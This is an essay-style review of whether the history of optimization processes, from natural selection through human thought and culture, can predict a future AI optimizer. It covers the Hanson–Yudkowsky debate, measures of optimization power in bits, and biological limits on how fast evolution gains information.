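# Can the history of optimization processes, from natural selection to human learning, predict future optimizers?

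## The argument from past optimizers to a future one

An optimization process reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some criterion and would be very rare by chance. Natural selection, the oldest known example, produced eyes, wings and immune systems. Human thought is another example, and it has produced ploughs, vaccines and computers. It appeared very late in the history of life and works much faster than natural selection, which produced it. Some writers infer from this history that another, much better optimizer, usually identified as artificial intelligence (AI), will arrive quickly. Others accept the same history but draw quite different forecasts from it.

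### Selection, learning, culture and training

Natural selection needs things that copy themselves with occasional errors, as organisms do when they pass on genes and a few of the copies contain mutations. Most mutations do nothing or do harm, but those that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Mutations arise without regard to what would be useful, so the power of the process comes from accumulation. AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained this by contrasting replicators with stars in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the collected posts of his 2008 debate with economist Robin Hanson. A star that burns unusually long does not pass that trait on, so new stars vary in much the same way as earlier ones. A replicator's faulty copies are variations on a design that already works, and the best of them leave more copies, which later errors can improve further.

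Learning within a lifetime takes place in one brain, where experience changes the connections between neurons and so changes how the animal behaves. A cat can learn a good deal this way, but its knowledge vanishes when it dies, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008). Bees and beavers build elaborate structures, but they did not work out the designs themselves, and a beaver cannot build a hive.

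Humans also have cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who define culture as information that people acquire from one another, for example by teaching or imitation, and that can affect their behavior. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster than genes. People can improve a technique on purpose before passing it on, while mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. Techniques can also spread between unrelated people of the same generation, but genes pass only from one generation to the next. "Human learning" often refers to both what a single brain learns and what a culture accumulates, and it matters which one a writer means.

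A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Training starts from random parameters. A program compares the network's prediction with the actual next word, measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce it, and makes all the changes at once. It repeats this an enormous number of times on more text. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens this method, called gradient descent, to natural selection because it strengthens patterns that reduce error and weakens the others. One difference is that mutations go in every direction, while gradient descent calculates a direction of improvement before each step.

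### The argument in steps

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave an influential early version of the argument, though the astronomer Robert Jastrow had published a similar one in 1981. Vinge wrote that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possible outcomes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection could". Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

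Shortly before a conference on the subject in October 2009, a contributor to the forum LessWrong who posts as Liron retold the story for newcomers in *What is the Singularity Summit?* (2009). A replicator arose by chance in a tide pool and natural selection began. Some three billion years later, again by chance, selection produced a creature that could picture the world and predict the consequences of its own actions. Thought could now design an optimizer more powerful than itself, and Liron called what came next "the third era of optimization processes". As numbered steps, the argument goes like this:

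1. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes.
2. Human thought produces new designs far faster than natural selection does.
3. Human thought was itself a product of natural selection.
4. Human thought can now build optimizers.
5. So we should expect a further optimizer, much better than human thought, and by past standards it should arrive fast.

Evolution and people are only approximately optimizers, as Yudkowsky granted in his essay, since neither pursues one consistent goal. The approximation is good enough for this argument. Biologists do not dispute that natural selection produced the human brain, and people have already built optimizers, such as gradient descent.

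When Yudkowsky compares the speed of natural selection with that of human thought, he credits thought with a good deal that belongs to cumulative culture. He says selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while human programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But those programmers rely on programming languages, compilers and decades of other people's work.

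A reader of Liron's post asked whether the history was "predictively applicable or just a story". The reply was that a new and much better type of optimizer had appeared twice, that there was no particular reason to think it would never happen again, and that a good enough process that worked on itself and ran on a computer could plausibly be the third. This is a decent defense of "it could happen", but the argument's numbered conclusion is a good deal stronger.

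### Hanson and Yudkowsky on analogies

The question of what predictions the past can support is older than Liron's post. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity. Thirteen did, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Yudkowsky was forecasting very fast growth in AI ability, and Hanson asked what the forecast was based on, if not analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that nature contains no intelligences that enhance themselves, and that this was "not a time for analogic reasoning". But in the same message he cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as evidence that progress comes in leaps. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky now seemed to accept analogies,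 and that this history showed jumps in growth rates, not levels, since the number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. In a message of 10 September, Yudkowsky denied that he was relying on analogy. He said that he was simulating an abstract system, and that the behavior of a self-enhancing AI was not like the rise of human intelligence or anything else.

A week later, Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, tried to settle the matter by asking Yudkowsky which past growth processes he would accept as relevant. His list included the evolution of the biosphere, world economic growth, human and animal learning, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware. If none of them counted, Hanson asked, what empirical support could the theory have? Yudkowsky replied the same day, "None, of course".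 He had written a design for an AI and meant to reason from that. He added that reasoning by analogy was worthless, even when the analogies favored his own side.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was telling the history of optimization at length himself, but he had not really changed his mind about what it could prove. He ended *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* by calling such history "mere analogic reasoning", with analogies that were "at best good for qualitative predictions". In his debate with Hanson that autumn, he gave the example that his view of optimization might let him say that things should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should be cut in half. He expected a break with the past because earlier optimizers had mostly left their own machinery untouched and a self-rewriting AI would not.

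Hanson argued that every forecast relies on some abstraction, so the question should be whether the abstraction suits its purpose, not whether it is an analogy or a cause. For example, a hammer's volume and mas​s matter when judging how hard it is to carry, while its texture and color matter when judging it as wall art. For the creation of machine minds, he preferred abstractions from the study of economic growth, which many researchers had tried on many cases, to those Yudkowsky had developed alone. Yudkowsky replied that choosing what to group together already depends on a view of causes. He wrote that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly completes the thesis by itself.

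So the best-known writer associated with the sequence of optimizers did not base his forecast on it. People who want to base a forecast on it, as Vinge and Liron did to some extent, need to specify which forecast they mean.

### Five forecasts

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, complained that the claims under discussion were too vague to assess. Yudkowsky had predicted minds with a billion times a human's raw power, but machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic, so what was the measure? And by when? Most people would accept that something of the kind might happen within a billion years. Both complaints still apply to a conclusion like the one in step 5, which runs together five separate forecasts:

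- A further optimizer will appear.
- It will be better than human thought.
- It will be better by some particular amount.
- It will go from weak to dominant abruptly.
- It will do so by some particular date.

The history most strongly supports the forecast that another optimizer will appear. Natural selection produced human thought without intent, so one optimizer can produce another, and people are now deliberately trying to build optimizers.

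The sequence of past optimizers does not imply that the next one will be better. Lenat's program EURISKO, an optimizer built by people, applied its rules of thumb to improving those same rules, but in Yudkowsky's words it "ran out of steam". Natural selection produced many more such cases. Cat, bee and beaver brains are all optimizers of a sort, yet by Yudkowsky's own account animal brains were not major players until very recently. Many kinds of brain were weaker optimizers than natural selection before one kind, the human brain, overtook it. Someone who forecasts a better optimizer therefore needs a reason to think that AI resembles the human brain more than the beaver's, and the sequence alone does not provide one.

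The size of the advantage is even harder to predict. Vinge did not measure his "thousands of times". Perreault compared 573 rates of change in human artifacts from the archaeological record with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The traits were simple dimensions, such as the length of an arrowhead or the diameter of a pipe stem. Both kinds of rate look faster over short intervals, so he compared them over equal ones. Over one year, the artifacts typically changed about 1.5 times as fast as the animals. Over a thousand years, they changed nearly six times as fast, by about 42 percent against 6 percent. These ratios are far smaller than Vinge's, mainly because changing the size of an arrowhead is not the same as solving a problem, and may not even be an improvement. Thought may well be thousands of times faster at some tasks, but the size of its lead depends heavily on what one measures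 and over how long, and there is no obvious reason why the next optimizer should repeat any of these ratios.

How fast an optimizer works is easy to confuse with how abruptly it emerges. The premise that thought optimizes faster than natural selection concerns only working speed, and an optimizer that works fast can still emerge slowly. Even an emergence that is fast by past standards can take a long time. If human thought took a million years to emerge, a successor that emerged a thousand times faster would still take a thousand years.

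Hanson and Yudkowsky are a good example because they agreed on so much else. By Hanson's summary in 2008, both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact, and both thought it more likely than not within a century. Hanson also found nothing important to dispute in Yudkowsky's account of the origin of life. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded system would change suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. Hanson had expected emulations of human brains to come first, but machine learning progressed much faster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the case for gradual change passed to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who restated and extended it in 2018.

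Even Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on evolution. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Current forecasters also use evidence other than evolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate the computing power used in AI. The central estimates from the markets and the computing models fall in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, so the date can shift by decades depending on how the event is defined. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of the capability gain as a separate point of dispute. The sequence of optimizers could hardly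 have supplied a date, since it contains only one interval to extrapolate from, the roughly three billion years between the first replicators and human thought.

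## What an optimization process is and how its power is measured

The argument from past optimizers starts by putting natural selection and human thought in one category. That helps a forecaster only if both really do the same thing, and if it can be done to different degrees, since the next step is to claim that one optimizer is better than another. Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An exact definition is still an open problem, and *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of its agenda, lists it among the group's core problems.

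### Counting bits

To score an outcome on Yudkowsky's measure, list everything that could have happened and rank it from worst to best. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good as the outcome reached, so the process scores 2 bits.

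Each further bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. An outcome in the top thousandth scores about 10 bits, and one in the top millionth about 20. At 40 bits the share is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion, so someone picking at random would need about a trillion tries to do as well. Yudkowsky used logarithms because interesting outcomes are far rarer still. Shuffling the letters of a book a trillion times would not produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Luck can also produce a one-in-millions outcome, such as a lottery win, so the definition of an optimization process requires it to hit its targets reliably.

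Biologists arrived at the same formula to compare molecules by how well they do a job. The biochemist Jack Szostak introduced the quantity, called functional information, in 2003. Hazen and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, illustrate it with a ten-letter message to a fire department. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, about 140 trillion, and they guess that around a thousand of them, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place. Such a message therefore has about 37 bits of functional information (their text has 36). They then apply the formula to RNA strands that bind to a target molecule.

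Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, arrived at the same measure in another way. They asked how much shorter a description of an organism becomes once you know which types of organism do well in its environment. They proved that this reduction is always within four bits of the logarithm of the number of possible types divided by the number of types at least as fit as the organism. They expect the reduction to be thousands of bits or more for an individual in a natural population.

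The same formula covers an RNA strand produced by selection and a message written by a person, which is decent support for treating selection and thought as the same kind of thing. But *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) also applies it to the elements formed in stars and the minerals of a cooling planet, where the "function" that selection favors may be only stability. The paper proposes a general law that functional information rises wherever many configurations undergo selection. If this is right, minerals belong in the same category as animals and engineers, yet nobody concludes from the history of minerals that a much faster kind of mineral will appear. Belonging to the category therefore predicts very little by itself.

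### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set of starting configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. This definition does not start from an outcome and a ranking. Flint calls the larger set the basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

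Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It uses gradient descent with a single parameter, its current guess, which starts at 1. He points out that you can stop the program halfway, change its current guess to another number and let it continue, and it will still end at the square root of two. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if you did this. A team of builders has the same property as the program. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the team rebuilds it in the morning and the house still gets finished. A satellite lacks this property because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after someone nudges it.

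Yudkowsky measures optimization by how unlikely the result was. Flint defines it by how much interference a whole system, including whatever does the optimizing, can absorb. He also suggests describing such systems by their retargetability, or how easily a tiny change would give them a different target. For example, changing a few values in a robot's memory can make it put a vase in another room, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different valley.

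### A ball, a dam, a species and an engineer

Suppose a valley consists of a thousand equal patches of ground, and a ball rolls down and settles on the lowest. If we rank the patches by height and treat them all as equally likely, the ball scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. But the measure is meant to capture how improbable the result would be without optimization, and a ball that nobody touches rolls to the bottom every time, so with that as the baseline the score is zero. By Flint's definition, the ball and the valley do form an optimizing system, though a weak one. It can recover from a push but not, in his example, from someone turning the ball into a cube.

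A beaver's dam scores high on Yudkowsky's measure because hardly any random heap of branches, mud and stones would hold back a stream. The score doesn't separate the work of the beaver, which built the dam, from that of natural selection, which produced most of the design. The beaver and its stream fit Flint's definition well, since a beaver that finds a hole in its dam will plug it. They are hard to retarget, however, because no small change to the beaver would make it build a hive.

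Peck and Waxman's version of the measure applies directly to a species, by ranking the possible types by fitness and counting. Flint's definition fits over short periods, because selection removes harmful mutations as they arise and so returns the population toward the types that do well. It fits less well over long periods, because the types that do well change with the climate, the predators and the parasites, partly in response to changes in the population itself.

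An engineer who designs a bridge easily passes both tests, because very few arrangements of steel would carry the traffic and she can cope with a late delivery or a mistake in the survey. She is also by far the most retargetable of the four, since a one-page letter can switch her from designing a bridge to designing a tunnel. A breeder can redirect natural selection by choosing which animals reproduce, but that takes many generations.

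Selection and thought are both optimization processes under either definition, so the premise is true. But one of the definitions is so easy to meet that the ball counts too. The features that make the engineer so much more impressive than the ball are matters of degree, and some of them, such as learning, are in neither definition. Learning lets an engineer cope with conditions that neither she nor her ancestors have met.

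### What the bits leave out

The bit score depends heavily on the ranking and on the list of possibilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that creates the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores far more bits. The environment matters too, since finding a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises the question of what counts as a "random try". A wobbly chair is an astonishing achievement compared with random arrangements of atoms, a modest one compared with random arrangements of planks, and none compared with the average work of carpenters. Yudkowsky noticed this in his original essay, where he wrote that people discount solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee would find very hard.

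The score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. In the RNA experiments that Hazen and colleagues describe, strands that bound their target ten times as strongly were about a thousand times as rare, so a tenfold improvement in binding corresponded to about 10 bits, but that ratio would be different for another molecule or another job. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix the measure by weighting outcomes by their value above the worst one. This fails because anyone can shrink the score as far as they like by adding to the list an imaginary catastrophe with no chance of happening.

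For comparing speeds, the measure's most serious omission is the time and effort a search takes. Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A process that makes a trillion random tries and keeps the best will usually score around 40 bits, and so will a designer who reaches an equally good result on the first attempt. Another reader wrote that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems easier than finding the highest of many, although both can earn the same score. Yudkowsky replied that he was only trying to measure the size of the target, not how hard it is for a particular kind of search to find. That is reasonable, but anyone who wants to say that thought is faster than selection then has to divide the bits by something else, such as years, trials or computing operations.

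Selection poses its own difficulty because it does not always rank outcomes consistently. One gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. There is then no fact about which outcomes rank "at least as high". Even when a ranking exists, it applies only to one environment at one time. Wong and colleagues insist that functional information exists only relative to a stated function, so an enzyme that scores high for one reaction scores zero, or close to it, for most others.

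This makes it hard to say that evolution as a whole has made progress. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams argued against assuming that it has. According to Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Williams reasoned that copying errors constantly degrade a genome, and that much of selection goes toward removing them. The more useful genetic material a species has, the more errors selection must remove, so there is a limit to how much the species can maintain. Williams thought that most species reached their limit long ago, and that new adaptations have since replaced old ones instead of adding to them. He saw no reason to believe that mammals are more complex than dinosaurs were. If he was right, we can't predict the next optimizer by extending a rising curve of evolution's total achievement. Wong and colleagues do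 expect functional information to rise, but only where the range of possible configurations grows or the demands of selection become stricter. They concede that nobody can currently calculate it for most complex evolving systems.

### How much selection can learn in a generation

It may be impossible to measure how much selection has achieved in total, but biologists have tried to work out how fast it can add information to a species. The simplest case is asexual reproduction. Suppose each individual leaves two offspring and half of all offspring die before breeding, so the population stays the same size. A variant spreads fastest if only its rivals die, and even then its share of the population only doubles each generation. A variant that starts as one individual in 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to take over. Selecting one type in 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, so the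 population has gained at most one bit per generation.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached this figure in 1961. He built on work by J. B. S. Haldane, who had shown that replacing one gene variant with another takes the same number of deaths whether selection is strong or weak. When selection is weak, fewer carriers of the old variant die in each generation, but the replacement takes more generations. Kimura saw that this number of deaths is exactly the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains.

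Larger families allow more selection. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) defends a claim Worden first published in 1995, that if a pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. If 2 of 16 offspring survive, selection keeps one in eight, which gives 3 bits. The species has to divide that total among all its traits, from its immune system to its brain.

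Real rates should be much lower, because selection is rarely so strict. Worden gives the example of an innovation, perhaps a new sense organ, that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. An animal has about a one in a trillion chance of getting all of it by luck, so he splits it into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth a 2 percent advantage. About one animal in 16 has any given stage by chance. With a 2 percent advantage, that sixteenth takes around 130 generations to grow into half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, and waiting for useful mutations to appear would lower the rate further.

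Sex may let selection add far more information to a genome in each generation. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay analyzed a model in which a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. With a million sites set at random, the average genome has 500,000 good ones, and the typical spread around that average is about 500. Killing the less fit half raises the average by about 400. Without sex, copies of the best genome would soon fill the population, and further gains would depend on new mutations. With sex, each round of mating puts the good sites into new combinations, which restores much of the spread, so the next cull can add hundreds more. MacKay concluded that sexual species can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, or a thousand for this genome.

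Counting good sites differs somewhat from counting bits in Yudkowsky's sense. About a fifth of all random genomes would do as well as the average survivor of the first cull, so that cull gains only about 2 bits on his measure. Later culls gain far more, because genomes with many more good sites are extremely rare. A perfect genome represents a million bits of optimization, and the model reaches it in about a thousand generations, so MacKay's figure holds as an average over the whole process.

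Worden rejects the model partly because he thinks the information that matters is what shows up in bodies and behavior, not in DNA. More importantly, he thinks it is absurd to add up the effects of genes as if they were independent. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like a product than a sum.

Treating fitness as a product is not enough to defend Worden's limit, because MacKay's model depends only on which half of the population is fitter, and ranking genomes by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. Worden's ten-stage example has a similar weakness, since it has the stages spread one after another. If the stages help independently, they can spread at the same time and sex can bring them together. His objection holds where the best choice at one site depends on what is at the others, as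 it often does within a protein.

Peck and Waxman show how much this matters with a standard model in which researchers can set how strongly sites interact. For a bacterium with 5 million sites and no interaction between them, selection reaches the best possible genome and changes about three quarters of a random starting sequence. When every site interacts with every other, selection gets stuck after about 17 improvements. Real genomes are somewhere in between, and interactions are common. In the lecture slides *Precision of adaptation*, Watkins agrees with MacKay that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution, but adds that a species needs a suitable genetic code, with information spread across many sites, to use that capacity. Nobody has established the limit for an actual mammal.

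Yudkowsky withdrew his own calculation of a maximum size for the useful part of a genome. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he accepted the limit of about one bit per generation for mammals and reasoned that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. Mammals make about one copying error per hundred million DNA bases per generation, so he concluded that selection could maintain at most about a hundred million useful bases, or 25 megabytes. He then wrote a simulation to check this, but the results did not match, and he added an addendum advising readers not to cite the calculation.

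The later summary explains the mistake. Removing a mutation may take a death, but the same death can remove many others, because the animals that die tend to carry the most mutations. If mating is random and selection always removes the worst half, the amount of DNA a species can maintain grows with the inverse square of the error rate. At mammalian error rates that would allow about 10¹⁶ bases. The human genome has only 3 billion, so the bound does not constrain it. There is also evidence against the 25-megabyte figure. Peck and Waxman put the share of the human genome that selection visibly protects at 7 percent or more, which comes to at least 49 megabytes. They warn against reading that as a measure of information, though, because in their strongly interacting model selection protects every site of an almost entirely random sequence.

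Yudkowsky still believed in some kind of speed limit on evolution. He argued that about one bit per generation fits the observed pace well, and that we do not see species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

### What "faster" means

Yudkowsky's example of a human engineer was a programmer who designs a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. If we assume that only one in a thousand versions of each part would work with the rest, the design is worth about 1,000 bits. A species that gains one bit per generation would need 1,000 generations to match it, or 20,000 years if a generation lasts 20 years. At the rate in Worden's example, it would need over 600,000 years. If MacKay is right, a species with a genome of 100 million sites might do it within a single generation.

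The programmer is faster in every comparison, but the margin varies enormously, partly because it depends on the species. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so 1,000 generations fit into two weeks. All these figures overstate the programmer's advantage because they leave out the earlier work she builds on and count only one species, while selection works on millions at once.

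Learning seems to get around the limits on selection. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, derives a limit on how quickly selection can move information from the environment into the genome, and concludes that learning can exceed it. An animal can learn that something does not work without any animal having to die. Krakauer adds that neither genes nor learned behavior can become more complex than the environment they respond to.

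Bits per year is a fair way to compare natural selection with people only if both are optimizing for the same target, and mostly they are not. Two of Yudkowsky's examples use targets that suit people. By his account, biologists know of only three occasions in 3.85 billion years on which evolution produced a freely rotating wheel, and any competent workshop can make one in a day. He also recalls the biologist Cynthia Kenyon remarking that a graduate student could achieve things in an hour that were beyond evolution in a billion years. But no engineer has made a cat, as selection has. People are faster at reaching goals that they can state and test, which include nearly everything in an economy but not everything that selection has made.

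Alternatively, we can score each process by its own standard, judging evolution by fitness and engineers by what their clients want. Both scores are in bits, but the shared unit is misleading because nothing determines how many bits of optimization in an immune system are equivalent to one bit in a bridge. Economists avoid this problem by valuing everything in money, but that works only for periods that had an economy.

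Another approach compares the processes by how much computation they involve instead of by what they achieved. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to match each process, as part of a forecast of when people could train an AI capable of transforming the economy. A human brain performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second for about a billion seconds gives roughly 10²⁴ operations for one person's learning up to age 32. For evolution, she added up the activity of all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to the first humans, and got about 10⁴¹ operations. She used these figures as rough extremes, and both are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

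The largest AI training runs passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025 and have grown since. They far exceed Cotra's figure for a lifetime but are still trillions of times smaller than her figure for evolution. Which comparison is right depends on how much of a person's ability comes from those 32 years. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while a neural network starts with random parameters and an architecture that people chose.

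## Which events belong in the sequence

Many things count as optimization processes, from a ball in a valley to an engineer, so a forecaster has to choose which ones to put in the sequence. Liron puts natural selection and human thought before AI, which suggests that a better thinker will come next. Other writers' lists of the major steps in the history of life range from four entries to 28, and they point to quite different successors or to none.

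### Generality and accumulation

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky offers two tests for a major optimizer. It must be able to produce a wide range of things, and its products must build on earlier ones and become more complex over time. Natural selection passes both tests, but he thinks animal brains failed both until very recently.

A bee's brain clearly fails, because it builds little besides hives, and any improvements in hive design accumulated in bee genes. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) describes an experiment that shows how narrow an animal's building skills can be. Beavers hate the sound of running water and will try almost anything to stop it. When a researcher named Wilsson played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

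A cat is somewhat more general, because it can learn things no ancestor encountered, such as how to open a particular cupboard, but it still fails the accumulation test. A scientific community easily passes both tests, because it produces both vaccines and telescopes, and a student can start from results that took other people centuries.

Early humans are the hard case. According to Dennett, our ancestors tamed fire hundreds of thousands of years before they had language. They also made stone tools, so they did a wider range of things than other animals. But the design of their hand axes changed little for about a million years, so any accumulation must have been extremely slow. Chimpanzees make it even harder to draw a line. Some groups fish for termites with sticks and others leave the termites alone, which suggests that chimpanzees learn techniques from one another.

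Yudkowsky does not say how much generality or accumulation is enough. Depending on the threshold, the human optimizer appeared more than a million years ago or within the last hundred thousand years. The choice makes its arrival look slow or sudden, so a forecaster can use the same history to predict either for the next optimizer.

### Brain, culture or both

It is also unclear whether the second optimizer in Liron's sequence is the individual brain, cumulative culture or the two together. Yudkowsky gives most of the credit to the brain. He grants that writing and science were powerful enough to shape history, but says they are far less complex than the brain. He argues that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not get them far, and that all the self-help books of the twentieth century cannot turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, whose advantage he attributes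 to a few minor genetic quirks.

Dennett gives much more of the credit to language. He thinks comparing a human brain with a dolphin's is almost beside the point, because language has joined human brains "into a single cognitive system that dwarfs all others". He means that each person benefits from other people's thinking, not that humanity has one giant mind. Some of that thinking has never been fully understood by any single person.

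Yudkowsky's own tests suggest that the brain alone does not belong in the sequence. He says that human products accumulate because people pass on skills through language and writing, so a person who had never learned anything from anyone would fail the accumulation test, much as a cat does. But culture also needs the right kind of brain, or chimpanzees would have developed their termite sticks further. Figures from the AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, help separate the brain's contribution from culture's. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the mix of genes only slightly. Most of what a person learns is lost when they die, but culture preserves some of it. Because the brain supplies most of the speed and culture allows the results to accumulate,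 it seems best to treat them as one optimizer with two parts.

Each answer suggests a different kind of third optimizer. If the brain was the second optimizer, the third should be a better individual mind. It could be a single machine, and the outcome would depend on how well someone designed it.

If culture was the second event in the sequence, the third should be the arrival of a better way to store, share and build on knowledge. A machine no smarter than a person might qualify if it could pass everything it learned to a million copies of itself. But writing and the printing press also made knowledge easier to share, so either could count as the third event, though neither overtook human thought.

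If the second optimizer was brain and culture together, a brilliant machine without access to human knowledge would be like a person raised alone. It would need to learn what people already know, as language models do when they train on human text, and then add to it. This view makes an abrupt rise by one isolated system less likely, but machines connected to the rest of science could still progress quickly.

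### Rival lists

Biologists have their own list of great steps. Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, proposed that life became more complex through a few changes in how organisms store and transmit information. The Information Philosopher's *The Major Transitions* gives the eight items on Maynard Smith's list:

- Replicating molecules came together inside compartments.
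- Separate replicators joined into chromosomes.
- DNA and proteins took over the work of RNA.
- Bacterial cells gave rise to cells with nuclei.
- Asexual clones gave rise to sexual populations.
- Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
- Solitary animals formed colonies with sterile castes, like those of ants.
- Primate societies became human societies.

In most of these steps, natural selection acquired a new kind of unit to work on, such as a cell with a nucleus or a colony of ants. A few, such as sex, changed how selection itself worked. Only the rise of human societies, with their language and culture, is a case of one optimizer producing another. (The very first replicators started natural selection, but no earlier optimizer produced them.)

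*Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) cut the list to seven. It dropped sex as a separate entry and added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Szathmáry conceded that anyone can define a list arbitrarily and wrote that the crucial question is how its items belong together.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) answered that question with a stricter definition in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*. They define a transition as happening when individuals that used to reproduce independently can reproduce only as part of a larger group, and almost no conflict remains inside the group. They recognize five kinds, and they exclude the genetic code, sex and language. Honeybee colonies qualify, but human societies do not, because people can reproduce without their society and conflicts within it are common. Their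 careful and useful list therefore includes the honeybee, which fails both of Yudkowsky's tests, and omits the one event his argument depends on.

Dennett's list suits the argument from past optimizers much better, because every entry on it is a way of generating possibilities and testing them. He calls it the Tower of Generate-and-Test, and it has four floors:

- *Darwinian creatures* have fixed designs, and selection tests the designs by killing the bad ones.
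- *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that work.
- *Popperian creatures*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out actions in their heads first. In Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".
- *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools and words that others have designed.

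Each floor of Dennett's tower makes failure less harmful. A bad design kills the creature, a bad action may injure it, a bad idea wastes a moment's thought, and avoiding a mistake that someone else has already made and described takes almost no effort. If the pattern continues, the next optimizer will test ideas with even less time and effort, which sounds a lot like Vinge's fast simulations. The tower gives three cases of an optimizer emerging from earlier ones, although the step to Gregorian creatures adds to Popperian thinking more than it introduces a separate process.

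These steps were not single events, however. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) compares the tower with a survey of how different invertebrates learn. He adds a floor for "Humean creatures", which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. This ability is very widespread, found even in a worm with 302 neurons, and may be 600 million years old. Trial-and-error learning is patchier. Researchers have reported it in bees, crabs and crickets but not in spiders or wasps. Godfrey-Smith concludes that it probably evolved several times, but warns that some gaps may exist only because the experiments haven't been done.

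If he is right, natural selection has produced new optimizers more often than Dennett's four floors suggest. The immune system is another example, though it appears on none of these lists. It generates variants of its antibodies and multiplies those that bind best, within weeks.

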